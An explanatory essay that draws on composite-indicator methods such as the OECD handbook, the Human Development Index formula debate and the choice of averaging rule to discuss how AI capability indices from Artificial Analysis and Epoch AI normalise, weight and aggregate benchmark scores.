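# Composite indicator methods outside AI and their lessons for AI capability indices

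## What is a composite indicator, and what goes into one?

A composite indicator is one number computed by a stated rule from several separate measurements, called its components. The best-known example is probably the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The United Nations Development Programme publishes it for nearly every country. Consumer price indices, the usual measure of inflation, are composites too, and so are most university rankings.

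An AI capability index is a composite indicator that measures AI models instead of countries. Its components are the models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Two prominent indices come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation.

### Three families

Composites differ most in where their weights come from. The HDI's builders judged that health, education and income should count equally, and the index combines them in a geometric mean (the cube root of their product). Staff at Artificial Analysis likewise pick the tests in their index and decide how much each one counts.

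A consumer price index takes its weights from household spending. If rent is 30% of the average budget and bread is 1%, a 10% rise in rents raises the index by 3%, while a 10% rise in bread prices raises it by 0.1%. Statisticians still argue over the formula, but they don't have to judge how important bread is. People don't buy coding points and physics points separately, so AI benchmarks have no prices or budget shares to use as weights.

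The third family is the latent-variable index, which estimates a quantity that nobody can observe, on the assumption that this quantity causes the component scores. School examinations work this way. Examiners assume that ability produces right answers, and they infer ability from the answers. Epoch's index is also of this kind. The direction of cause affects what happens when a component is removed. Long life is part of the HDI's definition of development, so dropping life expectancy would change what the index measures. An examination that loses one of its forty questions still measures roughly the same ability, a little less precisely.

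### The OECD handbook

The standard guide to building composites is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The project began at a 2003 workshop, where participants asked for international guidelines. Composites were multiplying (a 2006 review listed more than 160), and their builders used a wide range of methods. Many statisticians and economists also distrusted existing composites, partly because the builders disclosed too little about their data and methods.

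This reflects an older disagreement about whether to combine indicators at all. "Aggregators" hold that a single summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts attention from the press, and therefore from politicians. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider any weighting arbitrary. The OECD does not try to settle the matter. It compares a composite to a mathematical model, which depends more on the modeller's craft than on agreed scientific rules and is justified by being fit for its purpose and convincing other experts.

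The OECD lists several advantages of composite indicators. They summarise a complicated reality, are easier to read than many separate figures, can track progress over time, and help the public hold governments to account. It also lists drawbacks. A badly built composite misleads, and people are tempted to draw simple conclusions even from a good one. Interested parties can bend a composite to support a policy they already favour, and they can fight over the choice of components and weights. A composite can also hide a serious failing in one area, and it can lead to bad policy if the builders leave out whatever is hard to measure. Openness about the method helps with several of these problems, but not with the omission of what is hard to measure.

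An overall score can hide details that matter when choosing an AI model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 overall, 12 points behind the leader, but it had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Someone choosing a model for that work by overall score alone would have passed it over.

The OECD sets out the building of a composite as an ideal sequence of ten steps:

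1. Theoretical framework: define what the index should measure and what its parts are.
2. Data selection: choose components for their relevance and quality, and not just because the data exist.
3. Imputation of missing data: decide whether to drop subjects with gaps or to fill the gaps with estimates.
4. Multivariate analysis: find out which components move together, and whether that pattern fits the framework.
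5. Normalisation: put the components on a common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: settle how much each component counts, and whether a high value on one may make up for a low value on another.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other defensible choices, and see which choices alter the result.
8. Back to the data: take the index apart again to see what drives each subject's score.
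9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with outside measures that ought to agree with it.
10. Visualisation: choose a presentation that is clear and does not distort.

A choice at one step can constrain choices at the others, so the builder also has to check that they fit together. The OECD illustrates the steps with the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite of eight components such as patents, internet access and years of schooling. It warns that the index is a teaching example, not a model of good practice.

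Most of this carries over to AI with little change, except for the handling of missing data, because the gaps are much larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. The gaps are probably not random, since developers have an incentive to report the tests on which their models did well. The OECD warns that no statistical test can detect whether gaps depend on the missing values themselves. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by running its tests itself. Epoch AI uses a method that does not need a full table, and it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards to dilute any selective reporting.

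### Normalisation

Life expectancy is measured in years and income in dollars, so they can't be averaged directly. The OECD describes nine ways to put components on a common scale, and the ones below matter most for capability indices. In each formula, x is a subject's raw value on one component.

| Method | Normalised value | Where the reference points come from |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max over the observed range | (x − min) / (max − min) | the lowest and highest values among the current subjects |
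| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | the average and spread of the current subjects |
| Goalposts | (x − L) / (U − L) | a minimum L and maximum U, fixed in advance |
| Distance to a reference | x / r, or (x − r) / r | a target, an average or a chosen subject r |
| Rank | position of x in the order | the current subjects |

Min-max scaling gives the worst subject 0 and the best subject 1 on every component. On a saturated test where the models score 95%, 96% and 97%, it spreads them over the whole scale, and the differences it magnifies may be mostly noise. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a subject lies above or below the average. It has no ceiling, so one extraordinary result can strongly affect the composite, which is fine if the builder wants to reward such results. Distance to a reference is easy to explain, but when the reference is the current leader, everyone's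 score depends on one value that may be an outlier. Ranks are not distorted by outliers, but they discard the distances between subjects, so a lead of one point looks the same as a lead of forty.

Builders often make two adjustments before any of these. If a lower value is better, the builder has to reverse the component. Artificial Analysis, for example, measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer, and its index uses 1 minus that rate. If each further gain matters less, the builder can take logarithms, as the United Nations did for telephones and electricity in the Technology Achievement Index.

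For AI, it is important whether the reference points depend on the current subjects. Suppose three models, A, B and C, have taken a coding test and a science test, and each model's index score is the plain average of its two normalised scores. Then a much stronger model, D, is added.

| Model | Coding | Science | Min-max index before D | Min-max index after D | Index with goalposts 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
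| A | 40% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 80% | 55% | – | 1.00 | 0.675 |

Before D is added, the coding scores run from 20% to 40%, so A gets (40 − 20) / 20 = 1 for coding. With D, they run from 20% to 80%, and A gets 20 / 60 = 0.33 for the same answers. All three older models lose points, though none of them has changed. Worse, A and B swap ranks. D triples the coding range but widens the science range by only a quarter, so A's lead in coding shrinks far more than B's lead in science. Adding D has, in effect, changed the weights. With goalposts at 0 and 100, adding D doesn't change the older models' scores, and A stays ahead of B.

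The z-score has the same weakness. Adding D raises the average coding score in the example from 30% to 42.5%, so A, which had the best score of the original three, falls slightly below average. This is an occasional nuisance for a country index, because new countries are rare and existing ones change slowly. It would happen with nearly every frontier AI release, so min-max over the observed range looks like a poor choice for an AI index.

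The difficulty with goalposts is that somebody has to set them. The HDI uses 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 years scores (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.80. Most AI tests seem to have built-in goalposts of 0% and 100%, but the usable range can be narrower. Ho and colleagues point out that random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that errors in a test can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

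Some AI tests have no natural maximum score. AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, reports an Elo rating like those used in chess, which rises when a model's work beats other models' work in head-to-head comparisons. To fit this rating into the index, Artificial Analysis computes (Elo − 500) / 2000 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which sets goalposts at 500 and 2500. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is fixed at 1000 to anchor the scale, gets 0.25. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led the test in October 2026 with 1812, gets 0.656. AA-Briefcase carries 15% of the index, so 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 of an index point. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index, so models added later don't change it.

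Any model above 2500 would get 1, so the index would no longer show which of two such models was better. Artificial Analysis has reserved the right to change the two goalposts as models improve, which seems sensible but means that they are not permanently fixed.

### Two indices of AI capability

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tests fall into four categories, each of which counts for a quarter of the index. The current version, 5.0.1, from November 2026, has the same tests and weights as version 5.0, released on 27 October. The only listed change is more robust grading of the physics test, for which the company regraded every model.

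| Category | Component | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business software) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (tasks on long professional documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real open-source code) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% |
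| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual knowledge) | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, avoidance of false answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions from many fields) | 10% |

Readers can easily work out how each test affects a model's index. Ten more percentage points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points, and ten more on GDP.pdf add half a point. The index covers less than the word "intelligence" might suggest. Its tests are in English and mostly in text, and Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58. On the same day, the company started a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

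The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It is not an average, so it has no published list of weights. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable one should score higher. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Two benchmarks in Epoch's data, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes well between models near its difficulty level, but hardly at all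 between models far above or below it.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone. Benchmarks are linked when they have some models in common, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can be placed on one scale without having taken the same tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On the two curves above, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI.

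All this assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues concede that it cannot, but assume it for simplicity. They found, for instance, that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version yields a range of plausible values for each AI model, and Epoch publishes the average along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The new version's statistical distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch moves such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The step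 could matter because, on ARC-AGI's curve, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% corresponds to a capability only 22 points above it.

Epoch also leaves out tests with Elo ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, whereas Artificial Analysis includes one by using goalposts to rescale it. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so it warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly when new results for other models come in. Min-max scaling over the observed range has the same property, but the ECI's shifts should be far smaller than those in the invented example, because a new model adds only a few scores to a very large pool.

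## Which average should combine the components?

Once the components are on a common scale, the simplest way to combine them is to take their arithmetic mean. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) did this with the HDI's three dimensions until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean. Economists then argued for years over the monetary value that the new formula puts on a year of life. The same choice of average has come up for AI, where it affects the scores much more.

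### The HDI formula

UNDP measures health, education and income with four indicators and normalises each one with goalposts. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list the current values:

| Dimension | Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Education | Expected years of schooling (children) | 0 | 18 |
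| | Mean years of schooling (adults) | 0 | 15 |
| Income | Gross national income per head | $100 | $75,000 |

UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country had a lower one in the 20th century. The maximum for expected schooling is 18 years, which corresponds to a master's degree in most countries. Income is in 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. UNDP takes its logarithm because an extra dollar does less for people who already have a lot. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score, and nine countries exceeded that limit in 2023.

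With LE for life expectancy and Y for income, the formula is:

- Health index H = (LE − 20) / 65
- Education index E = the arithmetic mean of (expected years / 18) and (mean years / 15)
- Income index I = (ln Y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)
- HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

In Benin in 2023, life expectancy was 60.8 years, expected schooling 10.4 years, mean schooling 3.2 years and income $3,806. These give a health index of 0.628, an education index of 0.396 and an income index of 0.550. Their geometric mean is the HDI, 0.515. The old method, an arithmetic mean, would give 0.525.

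Within the education component, UNDP uses an arithmetic mean, so children's schooling can fully make up for adults' lack of schooling. UNDP considers this fair to the many developing countries that are trying to get all their children into school but whose adults had little schooling.

### Arithmetic, geometric and generalised means

Under an arithmetic mean, the three dimensions are perfect substitutes. A country that loses 0.1 on health can make up for it with 0.1 on income, however bad its health already is. Critics had objected to this since the early 1990s. UNDP changed the average mainly to remove this perfect substitutability, so that the HDI would reflect how well rounded a country's development is.

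Under a geometric mean, proportional changes offset each other. If the health index halves, another index has to double to make up for it. A gain of 0.1 therefore raises the composite more on a dimension where the country scores 0.2 than on one where it scores 0.8. Economists call this imperfect substitutability.

Both means belong to one family, the generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

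Here the s terms are the normalised components. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest component. Lowering p reduces how much high components can compensate for low ones.

| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
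| Even: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uneven: 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Benin: 0.628, 0.396, 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.396 |

The choice hardly matters for Benin, whose three indices are fairly close. The same seems to be true of most countries, probably because health, schooling and income tend to rise together. Zambrano (2014), in *An axiomatization of the human development index*, found a rank correlation of 0.999 between the old and new formulas' country rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order.

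### The price of a year of life

An index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life. The price is the extra income that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Economists call this price a marginal rate of substitution. It equals the effect of one more year on the index divided by the effect of one more dollar.

For the geometric mean, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the HDI, which is (ln H + ln E + ln I) / 3. One more year raises this by 1 / (3(LE − 20)), and one more dollar raises it by 1 / (3Y(ln Y − ln 100)). The price of a year is therefore:

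Y(ln Y − ln 100) / (LE − 20)

Under an arithmetic mean with the same goalposts, an extra year of life expectancy adds 1 / (3 × 65) to the index and an extra dollar of income adds 1 / (3Y ln 750), where Y is income and 750 is the ratio of the income goalposts, 75,000 / 100. A year is therefore worth Y ln 750 / 65 dollars, or about 10% of income in every country.

| Country | Price under the arithmetic mean | Price under the geometric mean |
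|---|---|---|
| Y = $1,000, LE = 55 | $102 | $66 |
| Y = $50,000, LE = 80 | $5,090 | $5,180 |

The price under the geometric mean always equals the price under the arithmetic mean multiplied by I / H, the income index divided by the health index. In the poor country, the income index is 0.35 and the health index is 0.54, so switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the price by about a third. In the rich country, the two indices are nearly equal, so the price hardly changes.

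### The 2010 debate

Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, calculated these prices soon after UNDP changed the formula. Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new HDI gave longevity far less weight in poor countries than in rich ones, and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. With the goalposts of the time, a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $8,800 in Qatar. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, pointed out that a policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year would have counted as progress if it raised income by 52 cents per person a year.

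In Aid Watch's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi complained that a country's weakest component now limited its score, and in practice that component was very low income. The countries that lost most included Zimbabwe, Liberia, Malawi and Togo, whose health and schooling were decent for their income. Such countries had been celebrated in earlier Human Development Reports. Easterly and Freschi concluded that the method made Africa look worse than it should.

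Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points. This comparison fairly describes the region's relative position but hides part of the drop, because the world average fell too. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion held the data constant and found sizeable falls for countries with low HDIs, most of them in Africa.

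Ravallion found that the HDI implicitly valued a year of life 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher. Rodríguez argued that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and doesn't value lives at all. Income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries, so it takes many more dollars there to match a year of life. This explains part of the gap. An arithmetic mean of the same indices would also have produced a gap of 460, because it values a year at a fixed share of income. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean, and Rodríguez's argument about rich countries doesn't account for it.

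Ravallion was also right that longevity had lost weight in the new index. In Benin, an extra year of life adds 0.0051 to an arithmetic HDI and 0.0042 to the geometric one. But health is the best of Benin's three dimensions, and UNDP wanted imperfect substitutability, which makes a gain in a country's best dimension count for less than an equal gain in a weaker one. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitutability was a dubious feature of the old index, so he and UNDP disagree about how large the effect should be.

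The most shocking figures depend heavily on where UNDP set the minimum for income. In 2010 the minimum was $163 and Zimbabwe's income was $176, so its income index was about 0.01. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) quotes a later calculation by Ravallion that raising Zimbabwe's HDI from 0.14 to the next lowest, the Democratic Republic of Congo's 0.24, through health alone would require a life expectancy of 154 years. The HDI would have to rise by a factor of 1.7, and because health enters under a cube root, the health index would have to rise about fivefold. If UNDP had set the income minimum at $100, its present level, the implied value of an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have been about seven times higher, at nearly $4. That is still very low, but it shows how much the trade-offs in a geometric mean can depend on a minimum that nobody chose with those trade-offs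 in mind.

Ravallion proposed instead using an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which transforms each dimension so that further gains count for less, and then takes the arithmetic mean. For example, it could average the square roots of the three indices. An improvement still counts for more in a dimension with a low value, but the contribution of a year of life no longer depends on the country's income. Ravallion's version also dropped the logarithm of income, and Rodríguez complained that it did so without any ethical justification.

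Eduardo Zambrano defended the HDI against this proposal in *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* (2011). Their rankings mostly agreed, and where they differed, Zambrano considered the HDI's more faithful to its purpose. A later paper, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, argues that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI has more sensible rankings. So the better formula may depend on whether people use the index to compare countries or to choose policies.

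Anand wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean. His main objection to the new formula is ethical. He thinks an extra year of life should count equally everywhere, but the formula gives it less weight where people are poor or have little schooling. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that anyone would rather spend an extra year in good conditions than in bad ones, so that year should add more to a rich country's HDI. This doesn't make saving lives there more urgent, since the world can give priority to the worst off. I find no fault in this logic, but it requires a second formula to set how much priority poor countries deserve. Fleurbaey acknowledges that UNDP doesn't publish one and that its readers may therefore be misled.

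Two of Anand's technical points are also valid. First, if one dimension's index is zero, the geometric mean stays at zero whatever happens to the others, even though UNDP had said that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed. In a country with 0.4 for schooling and zero for income, raising health from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the new, geometric HDI at 0 but lifts the old, arithmetic one from 0.3 to 0.4. No country is actually at zero, and Fleurbaey calculates that the index becomes very sensitive only when a dimension is close to zero. Second, an arithmetic mean, unlike a geometric mean, can be split into the contributions of its components. This would matter to users of the Artificial Analysis index, who can now work out each test's contribution from the published weights. Under a geometric mean, the effect of a better score on one test would depend on the model's other scores.

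The trade-offs that the arithmetic mean makes between components are also arbitrary, because they depend on the chosen goalposts. Anand suggests goalposts of 40 and 90 years for life expectancy, which would reduce the range from 65 years to 50. With UNDP's present income goalposts, a year of life expectancy would then count as much as 13% of income instead of 10%.

### Ratios to a reference machine

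Computer engineers chose the geometric mean for a different reason. They often measure a machine's speed on a program by dividing the time a reference machine takes by the time the tested machine takes. In a 1986 article, *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued that the geometric mean is the right way to average such ratios. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes widely used test suites, averages its speed ratios this way.

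An invented example with two programs shows why:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Time for program 2 | 100 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, A as reference | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, B as reference | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, A as reference | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, B as reference | 1.26 | 1.00 |
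| Total time | 101 seconds | 44 seconds |

Whichever machine is the reference loses under the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean puts A ahead by 26% with either machine as the reference, because changing the reference multiplies every machine's score by the same number.

The last row illustrates the standard objection to the geometric mean. B finishes the two programs in less than half the time A takes, so someone who runs both equally often should buy B, yet A has the better score. A geometric mean of ratios doesn't correspond to the time that any actual set of jobs would take.

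The HDI gets a similar benefit from the geometric mean. If UNDP raised the maximum for life expectancy from 85 to 90, the change would multiply every health index by 65/70 and leave the ranking unchanged, except for the few places already above 85. Under an arithmetic mean, the same change would reduce the weight of health. Changes to the minimums don't cancel this way because the formula subtracts them, which is why the floor for income caused so much trouble.

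Most AI benchmarks already run from 0% to 100% and need no reference model, so the engineers' argument barely applies to them. The objection about total time still applies. The plain average of a model's accuracies is its chance of solving a random task from a randomly chosen test. The geometric mean has no such direct interpretation, but if successes are independent, it ranks models by their chance of solving one random task from *every* test, so it suits work in which every step has to succeed.

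### Uneven abilities in AI models

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. They weight each ability at 10% and add the scores. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

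GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide such failures, since a model could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia because it has no memory storage. They recommend publishing all the component scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which seems to call for an average that penalizes low scores more than theirs does.

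With equal weights, a model that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage still gets nine points for its speed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, blames the equal weights, but different weights wouldn't solve this because enough speed can make up for a complete lack of memory in any weighted sum.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) changes the average instead. Its measure averages the generalised means for every p from −1 to 1, so a model needs balanced abilities to score well. Fourati's starting score for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report.

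| Average | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-based measure | 7 | 24 |

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered Benin's score by 2%, while it lowers GPT-5's by almost three-quarters. The choice of mean barely affects country rankings but can greatly change the results of an AI index, because AI models' abilities are much more uneven than countries' component scores.

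A geometric mean with a zero among its components should be exactly 0, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, and the published figure of 16 corresponds to one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 0.1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31, and with a floor of 1%, about 39. The 1% floor would also raise the coherence-based measure from 24 to about 36. Nobody can measure long-term memory precisely enough to tell a millionth of full marks from 1%, so much of the result depends on an arbitrary constant, as it did for Zimbabwe.

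Fourati also argues that the stricter scores fit other evidence. Two versions of GPT-5 got about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's stricter score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's stricter score of 7% is close to the 6% it got on a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because the percentage on a test depends on how hard its designers made it. An easier set of puzzles would have given results closer to the arithmetic mean.

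The general idea is more convincing than the numbers. Fleurbaey usefully suggests that, with a geometric mean or any stricter average, zero should mark a level so catastrophic that the other dimensions no longer matter. A life expectancy near 20 years arguably qualifies. An inability to retain anything new might also qualify for an AI model that is supposed to match a human adult, although GPT-5 was plainly useful despite it.

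### When a new test is very hard

A score of zero on a difficult new benchmark doesn't meet that criterion. Designers make new benchmarks hard so that they last, and the first models tested often score close to zero. Fourati reproduces results that Google published in 2025 for four models on 17 benchmarks. Three of those benchmarks are enough to show the problem: GPQA Diamond (science questions), SWE-Bench Verified (coding) and MathArena Apex (very hard contest mathematics).

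| Model | GPQA Diamond | SWE-Bench Verified | MathArena Apex | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 | 76.2 | 23.4 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 1.0 | 55.1 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 1.6 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 59.6 | 0.5 | 48.8 | 13.7 |

GPT-5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and slightly lower on coding. On those two tests, GPT-5.1 is ahead under both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. Adding MathArena Apex puts Claude ahead under the geometric mean, because Claude scores 0.6 points higher on that test. The three lowest Apex scores are consistent with one, two and three correct answers in 192 attempts, so a single lucky answer could decide the order.

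In a geometric mean with equal weights, the marginal rate of substitution between two tests is the ratio of the model's scores on them. For GPT-5.1, one point on Apex is therefore worth about 88 points on GPQA Diamond. The geometric mean also exaggerates progress once models begin to solve the new test. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, it quadruples, while the arithmetic mean rises by less than a third.

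More components dilute the effect of any one test. Over all 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 against 56.5, but Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42.3 against 39.7. Most of the reversal comes from a test of reading computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. This is a real weakness of one model, and a coherence-based measure should pick it up. But the formula treats it the same way as the low scores that nearly every model gets on a new test.

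Normalisation can make a geometric mean penalise a weak component more heavily. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a weighted geometric mean of ten abilities and by default sets the bottom of each scale at a strong existing baseline. Under a plain geometric mean, a system that failed to beat the baseline on a single ability would score zero overall.

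The HDI's treatment of schooling suggests a partial remedy, which is to take an arithmetic mean within each dimension and a geometric mean across dimensions. Suppose a builder first averages Apex with AIME 2025, an easier mathematics contest on which GPT-5.1 scored 94% and Claude 87%. Their mathematics scores become 47.5 and 44.3. The geometric mean across science, coding and mathematics is then 68.3 for GPT-5.1 and 65.8 for Claude, and one more right answer on Apex makes almost no difference. This works only if there is an easier test of the same ability. For an ability like long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero on every part, the builder would still have to decide what a zero means.

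## Do the published weights show how much each component counts?

In the Artificial Analysis index, FrontierCode has three times the weight of GDP.pdf, so one point on FrontierCode makes up for three points on GDP.pdf. But if all the leading models had the same FrontierCode score, the test would have no effect on their order, whatever its published (nominal) weight. A component's effective importance is how much it affects the final scores or ranks. This depends partly on its nominal weight, but also on how widely the subjects' scores on it differ and how those scores correlate with scores on the other components.

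### Spread and correlation

Suppose an index is the plain average of two uncorrelated components. The subjects' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first and 5 points on the second. Each component adds its squared weight times its variance (the square of the standard deviation) to the variance of the index. The first adds 0.5² × 20² = 100 and the second adds 0.5² × 5² = 6.25. The first therefore accounts for 100 / 106.25, or 94%, of the index's variance, although both have a nominal weight of one half.

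The builder could make the two components equally important by dividing each by its standard deviation, which amounts to weights of 20% and 80%. One point on the second component would then make up for four points on the first. That is harmless if the units were arbitrary. But a builder who thinks a point is worth the same on both components would have to give up that judgement to get equal importance.

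Correlation complicates things further, because the variance no longer divides neatly between the components. It is still possible to ask how much of the index's variance each component predicts by itself, which is its squared correlation with the index. With the same spreads and equal weights, the answers are:

| Correlation between the components | Predicted by the first | Predicted by the second |
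|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 94% | 0% |
| 0 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 75% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second component predicts the index well mainly because subjects that do well on it also do well on the first. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the predictions overlap.

Even when components have equal spreads, their weights may not show how much each one counts. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. All three have the same spread, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, while publications correlate with neither. On their own, publications predict 23% of the variance of the dean's index, while teaching and administration each predict 66%. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching.

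### The correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues measure importance with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For an index y and a component xᵢ, it is:

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here E(y | xᵢ) is the average index score of subjects with a given value of the component, and V is the variance. To estimate Sᵢ, one plots the index against the component, fits a smooth curve through the points, and divides the variance of the curve's heights by the variance of the index. The result is the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if that component were fixed. When the curve is a straight line, Sᵢ equals the squared correlation used above. A curve can also show relationships that a straight line misses, such as a U shape.

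The 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking shows how much the two kinds of weight can differ. The last column gives each correlation ratio divided by the sum of all six, which makes it comparable with the nominal weights.

| Component | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
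| Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

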